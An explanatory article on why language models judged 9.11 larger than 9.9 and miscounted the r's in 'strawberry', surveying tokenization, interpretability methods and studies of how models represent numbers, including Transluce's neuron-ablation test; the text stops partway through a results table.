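# Why language models said 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and miscounted the letters in "strawberry": the explanations and how far they were tested

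## What are the two errors, and what does it take to explain them?

Large language models, which chatbots such as ChatGPT run on, are programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. In the summer of 2024, two of their mistakes became running jokes. When people asked which number is larger, 9.11 or 9.9, several of the best models of the time chose 9.11. When people asked how many r's there are in "strawberry", the models usually answered two, although the word has three.

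The same models did well on harder problems. In *LLM The Genius Paradox*, Xu and Ma (2024) tested GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, which scored 86.3% on GSM8K, a standard set of school maths word problems. On 500 questions of the "strawberry" type, each about a random word and a random letter in it, GPT-4o scored 82.4%, while eight open models, which anyone can download and run, scored between 27.2% and 60.8%. An explanation of the "strawberry" error therefore has to be consistent with GPT-4o usually counting letters correctly.

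### Which is larger, 9.11 or 9.9?

The decimal question came from a dispute over a television vote. In mid-July 2024 the Chinese singing competition *Singer 2024* placed Sun Nan, with 13.8% of the online vote, above the American singer Chanté Moore, with 13.11%. Some viewers wrongly objected that 13.11 was the larger number, and one commenter suggested asking an AI.

The chatbots gave different answers. The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024), a reprint from the South China Morning Post, reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi and Baichuan's Baixiaoying were wrong at first and right after the user led them through the problem step by step. Alibaba's Qwen ran Python code, and ByteDance's Doubao got it right with an example about dollars. The question then spread on X through Bill Yuchen Lin of the Allen Institute and Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet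 and Mistral's model all picked 9.11 over 9.9. Goodside commented that bad maths had become rare enough in these systems for the remaining cases to shock people. On 17 July, polepole (2024), a user of OpenAI's developer forum, was already explaining in *Why 9.11 is larger than 9.9......incredible* that .9 is the same as .90.

Zhang (2024), in *Large language models, not good mathematicians at least present*, a China Daily column, reported that eight of 12 popular models answered wrongly. Such tallies deserve little weight, because chatbots choose their words partly at random and respond differently to small changes of wording, so a single trial is weak evidence. TechNode's *Large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024) lists Doubao among the models that failed, on the same day that the other report had it answering correctly. TechNode also reported that ChatGPT and Kimi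 switched to the right answer after users added "in terms of numerical value". The models may have first treated 9.11 as something other than a quantity, but a second try in the same chat differs from the first in more than the added phrase.

Some researchers use 9.8 in place of 9.9, which makes no difference to the error. In both pairs the digits before the point are equal, so the comparison depends on the digits after it. 0.9 and 0.8 are both larger than 0.11, but if the digits after the point are read as whole numbers, 9 and 8 are both smaller than 11. The same conflict arises between 9.11 and any one-decimal number from 9.2 to 9.9, and it arose between 13.11 and 13.8. It doesn't arise with the 9.90 in the Star's headline, because 90 is larger than 11 and 0.90 is larger than 0.11.

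### How many r's are in "strawberry"?

Complaints about "strawberry" are a little older. A bug report on OpenAI's forum, *Incorrect count of 'r' characters in the word "strawberry"*, describes ChatGPT answering "two" however often the user asked. On 19 June, w_c_online (2024) replied that the fault was easy to reproduce.

The software developer legoktm reprinted the best-known exchange, which had circulated on Mastodon, in a blog post of 10 August, *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* ChatGPT first said there were two r's and repeated this when the user asked whether it was sure. The user then asked for the r's in "straw" and "berry" separately. ChatGPT correctly gave one and two, added them up to three, and went on: "But in the combined word 'strawberry,' there are still only 2 'R's.'" When legoktm asked GPT-4o, it also first answered two.

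By the end of the month the joke was everywhere. Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024) collected posts from 26 and 27 August, among them one by the novelist John Scalzi, who complained that a chatbot would concede the right number and then return to the wrong one in the same conversation. A columnist at Inc. spelled the word out for ChatGPT, counting three r's on the way. The reply was that splitting up the word only made it seem to have three. Press reports about an OpenAI project named Strawberry appeared in the same weeks, but OpenAI's Noam Brown, in a remark that Willison (2024) reprinted, called the name a coincidence. (The fault outlived the meme in places: TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass* has a later ChatGPT passing "strawberry" and failing "cranberry".)

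The Mastodon exchange does not prove that the model had the correct count all along, because "straw" and "berry" as separate words are a different input from "strawberry". A correct answer to one input is weak evidence about what was available inside the model when it processed the other. Legoktm also typed the word with a space between each letter, and GPT-4o counted three, though he added that this trick had not always worked for him.

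One reader of Language Log noted that ChatGPT counted the r's in "raspberry" and "loganberry" correctly. "Loganberry" has two r's, so a model that answered "two" for every berry would also get it right. "Raspberry" is a better test because it has three r's and ends in "berry", like "strawberry". Whatever caused the error with "strawberry" apparently did not affect "raspberry", at least when that reader tried it.

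### How text reaches a model

A language model receives text as tokens rather than letters. A fixed procedure called tokenization cuts the text into these chunks, which may be whole words, parts of words, single characters or short runs of digits. Most current models use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring tokens that occur together most often in a large sample of text into a new token. Barolo (2026) says in *From Tokens To Agents* that the finished list usually has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens.

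Each token has a number, and for each number the model holds a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of values that it adjusted during training. The model receives only this vector. The number 15717, which stands for "berry" in GPT-4's list, doesn't show that the token has five letters or that two of them are r's. A model can still learn spellings from training text in which people spell words out or write about letters, but it has to learn them separately for each token.

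Published accounts disagree on how "strawberry" splits into tokens. Legoktm ran it through the GPT-4 tokenizer and got "str", "aw" and "berry", with the token numbers 496, 675 and 15717. Dataconomy's *GPT-5.2 still counts two r's in strawberry* (2025) and *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) both give "st", "raw" and "berry". Both splits spell the word, and both can be right for different models, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) gives "str", "raw" and "berry", which must be a mistake because it would spell "strrawberry".

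The split also depends on what comes before the word. *LLMs can't see pixels or characters*, an essay on tokenization, lists GPT-4o's tokens for the question "How many R's are in strawberry?". The word follows a space there, and the space and all ten letters form a single token, number 101830. So in the plainest form of the question, GPT-4o did not receive "strawberry" in pieces.

Numbers follow simpler rules. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, explain that the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 has a token for every string of one, two or three digits and splits longer numbers into groups of three from the left. So "9.11" becomes "9", the point and "11", while "9.9" becomes "9", the point and "9". The "11" is a single token, the same one that appears in "11 players" or "11 March".

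Model families differ in how they split numbers into tokens. A table in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) shows that Llama 3 keeps two-digit numbers whole, like GPT-4, while Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Phi use one token for each digit. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama switched from single digits in its early versions to chunks of up to three. If Mistral's chatbot in July 2024 used the same scheme as the Mistral model in that table, it received the "11" in 9.11 as two separate tokens and still chose 9.11, which would mean that the error can occur even when "11" is not a single token.

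### What happens inside

Nearly all of these models are transformers, stacks of processing steps called layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of such models, describe the arrangement as a shared channel. At every token position there is a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as the token's own vector. Each layer reads it and adds something to it, in two steps. Leaving out some rescaling, and writing *h* for the residual stream:

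*h′* = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h″* = *h′* + MLP(*h′*)

The next layer starts from *h″*. Since every step only adds, the final vector is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers added. Researchers can therefore ask how much each part contributed.

The attention step consists of several attention heads working in parallel. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give every earlier position, then copies in a mixture of information from those positions according to the weights. Heads are the only components that move information between positions, so for a model to compare 9.9 with 9.11, they must bring information about both numbers to the position where the answer begins.

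The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a much longer list of values, passes each one through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to the original length. Each entry in the long middle list is a neuron, and its value at a given position is its activation. A neuron with activation *a* adds *a* times its own fixed vector to the residual stream, so switching the neuron off removes exactly that contribution.

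After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks a high-scoring token, appends it to the text and runs again. In a GPT-4-style model that has already written "The larger number is 9.", the decimal error depends on whether "11" scores higher than "9".

Researchers want to find parts of a model that stand for recognisable things, such as "a date" or "the letter r". They call a direction or unit inside a model a feature when they have matched it to a describable concept. Single neurons are poor candidates because most respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that attention heads have the same problem. One remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a separately trained tool that splits a model's internal vectors into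 many features, only a few of which are active at once. These features are often easier to label than neurons, but Barez and colleagues warn that many of them may play no causal part in what the model does.

### Reading a model and changing it

Some methods read a model's internal vectors without changing them. One is the linear probe, a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains on those vectors. To look for letter counts, one would record the vectors for a few thousand words, fit the probe to predict the number of r's on some of them, and test it on the rest. Success would show that the count is recoverable from the vectors, but not that the model uses it. Sharkey and colleagues write in a heading that probes detect correlations "rather than causal variables".

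The logit lens applies the model's final scoring matrix to the residual stream at a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. Repeating this at each layer shows whether "9" or "11" scores higher and where the order changes. The results are rough because middle layers don't necessarily keep information in the form the final matrix uses.

Attribution estimates how far each component pushed the model towards a given output. It usually does this with gradients, which measure how much the output would change if the component changed slightly. The method takes little compute and can rank thousands of neurons at once. But Barez and colleagues note that different attribution methods can give substantially different accounts of the same prediction.

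The other group of methods interferes with the model while it runs. Ablation switches a component off, usually by setting its output to zero, and the researcher checks whether the answer changes. Steering raises or lowers chosen activations, often by adding a multiple of a direction to the residual stream, so it can strengthen a feature as well as suppress it.

Activation patching uses two runs of a model. Suppose the model fails on "9.9 or 9.11" and succeeds on "9.90 or 9.11". A researcher copies the internal vector at one layer and position from the successful run into the failing one. If the model then gives the right answer, the information that separates the two cases passes through that layer and position. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where the model carries the information that decides its answer.

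### Grades of evidence

Fitting the error is the weakest support an explanation can have. Within days, Zhang relayed an explanation that fits the decimal error, in which the models find that 9 equals 9 and then compare 11 with 9. Dataconomy offers one that fits the "strawberry" error. Two of the three tokens, "raw" and "berry", contain an r, so a model that counts tokens containing an r gets two. It would also get two if the word were split into "str", "aw" and "berry".

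GPT-4o's wrong answer is hard to explain as a count of the tokens that contain an r. When legoktm reproduced the error with GPT-4o, the question had no quotation marks around "strawberry", and in that position the whole word is one token. Counting tokens with an r would therefore give one, but GPT-4o answered two.

A correlation is stronger evidence. For example, models might miscount more often on words that split into more tokens, or a certain neuron might be more active when the model errs. But something else may cause both. Xu and Ma found that GPT-4o's accuracy fell steadily once words grew beyond about ten letters, and long words also tend to split into more tokens. A correlation between token count and errors could therefore come from length alone, and testing this would require comparing words of equal length. Results from probes and the logit lens are also correlational evidence.

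In a causal test, someone changes the supposed cause and measures the effect on the answer. The change can happen in three places.

The input is the easiest part to change. Xu and Ma gave several models the word as single-letter tokens. They had stated beforehand that better counting would support the tokenization explanation and that unchanged or worse counting would refute it. Counting did not improve. It is disputable how much this refutes, because the models had been trained on ordinary tokens. A commenter under *LLMs can't see pixels or characters* compared them to a person blind from birth, who does not see normally right after an operation.

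Researchers can answer that objection by training two models that differ only in how they split up text, or only in whether their data include spelling exercises, and comparing them. Training is expensive, so the models are usually small, and the researchers then have to argue that the result also applies to a system like GPT-4o.

The last place to test an explanation is the model's internal state, through ablation, steering or patching. These tests come closest to the mechanism, but their results are also the easiest to read too much into. A toy example with invented numbers shows how.

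A hypothetical small model compares two scores when asked for the larger of 9.9 and 9.11. The score for 9.9 is always 2. The score for 9.11 is 1 + 1.5*n*, where *n* is the activation of one neuron. On this question *n* is 1, so 9.11 scores 2.5 and the model answers 9.11. If a researcher ablates the neuron by setting *n* to zero, 9.11 scores 1 and the model answers 9.9, which shows that the neuron matters to the error.

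A successful ablation does not show what the neuron represents. Suppose the researcher searches a large body of text for the passages where *n* is highest, finds software release notes, and labels it a version-number neuron. That makes a satisfying explanation, since version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.9. But the neuron might instead respond to any two-digit token after a full stop, including in prices and clock times, and release notes might top the list only because they contain so many such strings. The ablation would give exactly the same result under either label, because it changes *n* from 1 to 0 whatever had set it to 1.

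To choose between the two descriptions, the researcher needs inputs on which they disagree, such as a till receipt with "4.50" on it. If the neuron fires on the receipt, the version-number label is wrong, or at least too narrow. It would also help to switch off other neurons of similar strength, to check whether removing almost any neuron that pushes the model towards "9.11" changes the answer.

Failed ablations also need careful interpretation. Barez and colleagues mention the "hydra effect", in which other components compensate for the one the researcher removed. A component can therefore matter in normal operation but seem unnecessary in the test.

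The most widely repeated explanation of the decimal error, that neurons representing Bible verses push the model towards 9.11, is based on an intervention of this kind. It needs separate evidence that the neurons have this effect and that they represent Bible verses.

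## Why might a model think 9.11 is larger than 9.9?

Software versions and calendar dates, like Bible verses, put 9.11 after 9.9, and people proposed both as explanations of the error. Other explanations are that the models may compare the digits after the point as whole numbers, or that the tokenizer may cause the error. All these explanations predict that a model will choose 9.11, so distinguishing between them requires asking other questions.

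### Versions, dates and verses

A model might read 9.11 and 9.9 as software version numbers, in which the full stop separates two counters and version 9.9 is followed by 9.10, then 9.11. The blog of 16x Eval, which sells tools for testing models, gives the examples of iOS 9.11, which would follow iOS 9.9, and World of Warcraft patch 1.11, which comes after patch 1.9. *Large Language Models Fail Basic Math*, an article on the posts of July 2024, credits the idea to unnamed social media users and suggests, half-jokingly, that models built by software engineers might read numbers as software engineers do. Models more likely learned this ordering from their training text, which includes a lot of code and release notes.

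In August 2025, a blogger asked ten model set-ups whether 3.11 or 3.9 is larger (*Which one is larger?*, 2025), avoiding 9.11 and 9.9 because the models might have memorised the answer. GPT-5 got it wrong without its "thinking" mode. In thinking mode, it replied that 3.9 is the larger decimal but Python 3.11 is a later version than Python 3.9, and asked which comparison the user meant. The blogger decided that the question was badly designed. GPT-5's reply shows that it could distinguish decimals from version numbers, but not that it got the answer wrong in the other mode because it read the numbers as versions.

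Read as a date, 9.11 is 11 September in the American order and 9 November in the European one, both of which fall after 9.9. In Gasman's forum thread *ChatGPT*, a participant reports that a former team leader said 9.11 is greater if one means American dates.

Chapter and verse numbers also run past nine without carrying over, so verse 11 of chapter 9 comes after verse 9. 16x Eval lists this reading too, along with numbered sections in books and academic papers. Researchers have also experimented by switching off neurons that they associated with dates and verses.

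### Eleven against nine

To put versions, dates or verses in order, people compare 11 with 9 as whole numbers. A model might have learned a wrong rule that compares decimals the same way, without mistaking them for another kind of number. Zhang's column described the error this way in July 2024.

A small test in *AI Got It Wrong* (2025), a personal blog post, suggests that models that make this mistake don't always read the digits after the decimal point as a whole number. The blogger asked several chatbots for the largest of three numbers that had the same whole-number part, followed by .11, .9 or .099999. Some chose the one ending in .11. The blogger attributes this to reading the digits after the point as a whole number, but a model that did so consistently would have chosen .099999, because 99,999 is larger than 11. Perhaps these models had learned that a zero straight after the point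 means a small number, and read the digits as a whole number only when there was no zero.

Many models receive the "11" in 9.11 as a single token. According to the tokenization explanation, the model therefore compares eleven with nine and picks 9.11 as the larger number.

These explanations can all be true at once. "The model compares 11 with 9" describes what the model does, while release notes, dates, verses and tokens are possible reasons it does so. A useful test of each reason is whether removing it would make the error go away.

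### Questions that would tell them apart

The table shows what each explanation predicts for four tests if it is the only cause. "Wrong" means the model should still make the mistake.

| Explanation | 9.11 or 9.9, "as decimals"? | 9.35 or 9.4? | 230.11 or 230.9? | 9.11 or 9.9, with one token per digit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software versions | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Calendar dates | right | right | right | wrong |
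| Chapter and verse | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Whole-number rule | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Tokenization | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |

The phrase "as decimals" rules out versions, dates and verses, but it doesn't correct a wrong rule for comparing decimals or change the tokens in the numbers. The number 9.35 can't be a date, because September has no 35th day, but it could be a Bible verse, such as Matthew 9:35. A number starting with 230 can't be either. The last test splits the token for 11, which should change the answer only if that token causes the error.

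Real results would be less clear-cut. A model that learned from release notes to read 9.11 as a version number might still do so when the prompt includes the words "as decimals", and a model might have several of these problems at once. Error rates over a few hundred pairs of numbers would therefore be more informative than single answers.

Two other pairs serve as controls, 9.90 against 9.11 and 9.2 against 9.35. Every explanation allows the right answer to both, because reading the digits after the point as whole numbers still puts them in the right order. A model that failed on these would have some other problem, such as a preference for the string "9.11" or for whichever number the question mentions last. *Large Language Models Fail Basic Math* reproduces an apparent failure of this kind, in which a chatbot claims that "9.11 is larger than 9.90 by 0.01". But the control only works in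 a fresh conversation, and the chatbot's sentence begins "As shown above", so it had probably already argued for 9.11 and was sticking to that answer.

The evidence for the "as decimals" test is only anecdotal, and it favours the explanations based on a confusion of settings. ChatGPT and Kimi reportedly corrected themselves when users added "in terms of numerical value". In Gasman's thread, ChatGPT first said that 9.11 was greater than 9.9, and someone then suggested asking about "the number 9.11". The reply to that wording gave the right answer before its reasons, so the model had not first worked through the problem in writing. *LLMs Misjudge Simple Number Comparison*, by Java Tech Enthusiast, reports that calling the values floating-point numbers, the programmers' term for decimals, could also correct the mistake. The article attributes the mistake to the tokenizer, although describing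 the values differently doesn't change their digits.

These accounts don't settle the matter, because nobody in them asked each version of the question often enough to measure the difference. A phrase like "the number" might also push a model towards the more careful style of a maths lesson, which could help whether the error came from a faulty rule or from an ambiguity in the question.

### Does the tokenizer cause the error?

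The tokenization explanation is often repeated as if it were established. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), a survey of how models handle basic number tasks, states that the tokenizer often splits 9.11 into [9, ., 11] and 9.9 into [9, ., 9], and that the model then compares the final tokens and wrongly answers that 9.11 is larger. The survey cites no experiment showing that models make this comparison.

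GPT-4 and Llama 3 do split the numbers this way. Ni's claim that the comparison takes place "in token-id space" is harder to accept, because the model receives each token's vector, not its ID number. Ni also reports evidence that the starting vectors of successive integers do not line up in order. If a model judges 11 to be more than 9, some later layer must have worked out how large they are. That leaves unexplained why the layer compares eleven with nine instead of one tenth with nine tenths. Having 11 as one token may make this mistake more likely, but that is a guess about what the model learns in training.

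Ni also tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on basic number tasks. When comparing decimals, Claude stayed above 90% accuracy at much greater lengths than the other two, while Gemini was better at counting digits. Ni counts this as support for the tokenization explanation. But the models also differ in training data, size and much else, so the tokenizer is just one of many possible reasons for the different results.

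Models that use one token per digit provide a better check. They split 9.11 into [9, ., 1, 1], so comparing the final tokens of 9.11 and 9.9 means comparing 1 with 9, which gives the right answer. In the August 2025 log, gemma-3-27b and qwen3-coder-30b both chose 3.11 over 3.9. The blogger did not look at their tokenizers, but other Gemma and Qwen models split numbers into single digits, including three Qwen3 text-search models in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026). If the two chat models do the same, they made the error without a token for 11, as Mistral's chatbot may have done in 2024.

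That would rule out the strong form of the explanation, that the error requires a token for 11. The evidence is weak, since each result comes from a single run on a compressed copy of the model. It also isn't evidence against the weaker claim that such a token makes the error more common. Testing that claim would require two models that differ only in whether they have a token for 11.

Ni proposes tokenizing numbers one digit at a time as the fix. In one passage, Ni wrongly cites Llama 3 as a model that does this, but it has a single token for 11.

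### How models represent numbers

Research on number representation suggests that models recover the individual digits inside a token such as 11. Without access to those digits, a model could hardly compare the tenths in 9.11 and 9.9.

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from models' mistakes in arithmetic. When models get 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833 wrong, they more often give answers like 633 or 823, with one digit wrong, than near misses like 831 or 834. Near misses would be expected if a model represented a number's size only approximately. When Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of its errors were in a single digit, often not the last one.

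Comparisons showed a similar pattern. Llama 3 8B had to pick the larger of two whole numbers below 1,000 that differed in one digit. It was right 94% of the time when the units digit differed, 97% when the tens digit did and 92% when the hundreds digit did. If the model had relied on overall size, pairs a few hundred apart should have been much easier than pairs a few units apart.

Levy and Geva then looked for the digits inside the model. They placed the digits 0 to 9 around a circle like the hours on a clock, so that digit *t* sits at the point

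(cos(2π*t*/10), sin(2π*t*/10)),

and trained a probe for each digit position to find this point from the model's internal vector. They trained the probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. On average over the layers from the third onwards, the probes got every digit of a number right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes that looked for digits in another base mostly stayed below 20%, and probes that looked for the whole number directly succeeded less than 1% of the time.

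Mistral 7B receives numbers one digit at a time, so it is not very surprising that it has learned their digits. Llama 3 8B has learned them too, even though it receives every number up to 999 as a single token.

Since a probe can find information that the model never uses, Levy and Geva also changed the digits in the model's internal representation. They gave Llama 3 8B a prompt such as "375 + 0 =", and at layer 3 they moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which adds or subtracts five. Changing the tens digit of 375 should make the model answer 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer 15% of the time for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. About half of all answers were close, for example with the changed digit off by one. A random number would match the intended answer 0.1% of the time, and a similar change based on a straight-line representation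 of size produced it less than 1% of the time.

So the model uses these digits to some extent. It may also use other representations, since the rate of exact hits was low, though Levy and Geva say that some of the information may have been passed on before layer 3. They studied only whole numbers and left fractions for later work.

Their result suggests one way the decimal error could arise, though the study didn't test it. A model could have every digit available and still compare the wrong ones. The probes label digits by their place in a whole number, counting from the right. In 11, the tens digit is 1 and the units digit is 1, while 9 has only a units digit. A model that compares tens with tens and units with units will find 11 larger. Digits after a decimal point should instead be lined up from the left, so that the first 1 in 11 is compared with the 9.

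Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, found that models also treat numbers partly as strings of characters. They asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. They then tried to predict the ratings from the numerical distance between the two numbers, on a logarithmic scale, and from their edit distance, which is the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. The edit distance between 100 and 200, for example, is 1.

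Numerical distance alone explained about 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone about 21%, and both together about 73%. Marjieh and colleagues then wrote the numbers as int(100) or str(100), which in programming mark a whole number and a string of text. The share explained by edit distance alone fell to about 16% with "int" and rose to about 31% with "str". The added context therefore changed how the models treated the same digits, although "int" did not fully remove the influence of the string.

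This mixture can cause mistakes. In another experiment, models had to choose which of two test tubes, containing a chemical at 685 and 791 parts per million, was closer to a target of 785. The 791 tube is closer, but 685 shares more digits with 785. Llama 3.1 8B chose the similar-looking number in about 37% of such questions, and in 47% when the numbers had five digits. For GPT-4o the rates were 0.02% and 0.41%.

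GPT-4o was also one of the models that chose 9.11, so a strong bias towards similar strings is not a good explanation of its error. Edit distance also doesn't measure which of two numbers is larger. The effect of "int" and "str" is more relevant. Marjieh and colleagues suggest that a model may first decide what type of thing a string of digits is and then apply the operations for that type. That would fit a model that treats 9.11 as a version number or a date. They leave the question of whether such a step causes numerical errors to future work.

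Other researchers find that models represent size as a smooth quantity. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) reviews the disagreement and argues for a logarithmic scale, on which 10 is as far from 20 as 100 is from 200. In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, differences on that scale explained 55 to 63% of the variation in distance between the internal vectors of numbers, while the number of digits explained only 8 to 15%. Cacioli also shifted these vectors along the direction of size. In early layers, this affected the model's comparisons about four times as much as shifts in random directions did, but in later layers, where the logarithmic pattern was clearest, it had hardly more effect than random shifts.

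A rough sense of size would not help much with 9.11 and 9.9. When Cacioli had Llama 3 8B compare quantities in different forms, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", it could tell them apart reliably only when they differed by about 20% or more. Since 9.9 is less than 9% larger than 9.11, a model probably has to work with the digits to get this comparison right.

### Correct inside, wrong in the answer

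A model may also correctly represent which number is larger internally and still give the wrong answer. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) presents the clearest evidence of this, using questions that compare a number in scientific notation with one in ordinary notation, such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?"

Yuchi and colleagues tested seven open models with seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable values a model learns in training). Each model saw one solved example before answering which of two numbers was larger. For each model, they also trained a linear probe to predict the larger number from the model's internal vector at the end of the question. They used 8,000 pairs of numbers for training and another 1,600 for testing. The models' own answers were right 50 to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The probes were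 right on at least 93% of the pairs for every model. GPT-4.1, a much larger model whose internal vectors are not public, answered 94% correctly.

A probe that has access to both numbers might compare them itself, so a high score does not prove that the model had compared them. Yuchi and colleagues also trained probes to estimate the size of each number, with a typical error of about 2.3% on their artificial questions for Mistral 7B and about 19% on numbers in scientific papers. Comparing two such estimates worked no better than chance when the numbers were within about 15% of each other. For four of the seven models, the comparison probe did much better than that, which suggests that these models had compared the numbers themselves.

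However, this comparison overstates the gap between the accuracy of the probe and that of the models' answers. The probe learned from 8,000 labelled pairs, while the models saw only one example, and some mainly copied its form. Llama 2 always chose the number in the same position as the example's answer, and switched to the other position when the researchers swapped the example's numbers. Every model improved when given more examples, up to five.

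Yuchi and colleagues then fine-tuned the models, which means that they continued the training on a specific task, here the same 8,000 comparisons. In one condition they trained each model only to give the right answer. In the other they also rewarded it for internal vectors from which the probe could read off the right answer. The combined training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, was

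*L* = *L*(answer) + 0.02 · *L*(probe).

If better internal representations lead to better answers, the added term should help. The table gives the percentage of test pairs answered correctly.

| Model | Answers before | Probe before | Answers after ordinary fine-tuning | Answers after fine-tuning with probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.81 | 95.62 | 86.69 | 89.69 |
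| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.19 | 97.38 | 84.06 | 95.19 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.81 | 98.44 | 94.44 | 94.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.06 | 94.81 | 96.44 | 95.81 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 50.00 | 96.44 | 95.69 | 99.31 |
| OLMo-2-1124-7B | 53.44 | 93.50 | 87.75 | 90.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.00 | 98.88 | 96.19 | 99.00 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 57% to 92%, and adding the probe loss raised it another 3.22 points. The probe loss helped the Qwen-based DeepSeek model most and made almost no difference to Llama 2. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 96.44% to 95.81%, a difference of about ten of the 1,600 test questions, which may be due to chance. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers were almost 40 points less accurate than the probe, but after ordinary fine-tuning they were more accurate than the original probe.

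This is a causal test of a training method, and it shows that the extra loss usually helps. But training changed the models' vectors and their answers together, so the test doesn't show whether the change in vectors caused the change in answers. Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that probing reveals "representation, not usage", and that they did not change a running model's internal vectors to see whether its answer changed.

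In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) found a similar gap when a model added numbers. They gave Gemma 2 2B sums of two three-digit numbers and chose a test set on which it was right about half the time. Probes could recover the first digit of the true sum in more than 90% of cases. They could already read the numbers to be added at layer 5, but could read the sum only in much later layers, so they were probably not just doing the addition themselves. Sun and colleagues cautiously conclude that the model holds partial, noisy information about the right result but fails to turn all of it into an answer.

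Neither study tested 9.11 against 9.9. Yuchi and colleagues had models compare numbers written in two different notations, while 9.11 and 9.9 are both ordinary decimals. They report in a footnote that models compared numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy, but they don't say which pairs they used. In random pairs like 570.23 and 871.6, the digits before the point nearly always differ and decide the comparison, so a model could get all of those right and still make the famous error. To find out whether a model that answers pairs like 9.11 and 9.9 wrongly still encodes their correct order, researchers would have to train and test a probe on decimals that differ only after the point.

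## What did switching off Bible-verse and date neurons show?

The Bible-verse explanation comes from Transluce, a non-profit research lab that launched in October 2024 with a set of tools for studying language models. One of them, Monitor, lets a user chat with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and inspect the neurons behind its answers. Transluce's write-up of Monitor used the decimal error as an example. When Transluce switched off 500 neurons it associated with Bible verses, the model's accuracy on a set of decimal comparisons rose from 55% to 76%.

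### From a wrong answer to a list of neurons

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in total. People can't inspect that many by hand, so Transluce had a language model describe them. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain the method in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. They ran a large collection of chats and web pages through Llama and recorded the excerpts on which each neuron's activation was highest. An "explainer" model, a version of GPT-4o-mini that they had trained to describe neurons, then read 10 to 20 of these excerpts, with the most active tokens marked, and wrote down what they had in common. Neuron activations in Llama can be negative or positive, so each neuron got one description for each sign. The descriptions cost about 4.6 cents per neuron.

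Monitor can rank neurons by activation, which shows how active each one is on a question, or by attribution, which estimates how much each one contributed to the answer. For a neuron with activation *a*, and an answer to which the model gives probability *p*,

attribution = *a* × ∂(log *p*)/∂*a*.

The second factor is the gradient.

Two neurons with invented values show why the rankings differ. Neuron A has an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.01, so its attribution is 0.04. Neuron B has an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.6, so its attribution is 0.3. Neuron A is eight times as active, but switching it off should lower log *p* by only 0.04, while switching off B should lower it by 0.3, which multiplies *p* by about 0.74. If the model gave the wrong answer a probability of 60%, switching off A would lower it to about 58%, and switching off B would lower it to about 44%.

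These are estimates, because the gradient is exact only for very small changes and may be quite different by the time the activation reaches zero. To measure a neuron's actual effect on the answer, the user has to switch it off and run the model again, which Monitor also allows.

Monitor also has an "AI linter", a language model that reads the descriptions of the neurons and groups those about the same concept. The name comes from programs that flag suspicious lines in computer code. Choi and colleagues say the linter sometimes fails to find informative groups.

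When the researchers asked Llama whether 9.8 or 9.11 was larger, it chose 9.11. The linter's clusters of active neurons included ones related to the September 11 attacks, gravity and Bible verses. Gravity probably appeared because falling objects accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared. But that association gives no reason to rank 9.11 above 9.8, so a concept can be active without explaining the mistake.

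The date neurons may also have been responding to dates in the prompt. In the description work, Choi and colleagues placed Llama's standard chat header, which contains the dates December 2023 and 26 July 2024, before the web texts. If Monitor used the same header, those dates also appeared before every question about decimals.

The researchers then switched off neurons for Bible verses and dates, and Llama answered correctly that 9.8 is larger.

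### The test on 1,280 questions

One corrected answer could easily be due to chance, so the researchers tested Llama on 1,280 questions. Each asked it to compare two numbers X.Y and X.Z, such as 14.7 and 14.12, where X was between 1 and 20, Y between 6 and 9, and Z between 10 and 13. The researchers set 500 neurons to zero at a time, about 0.1% of the total, and counted the correct answers.

| Neurons set to zero | Correct answers |
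|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Random sets of 500 | 54–57% |
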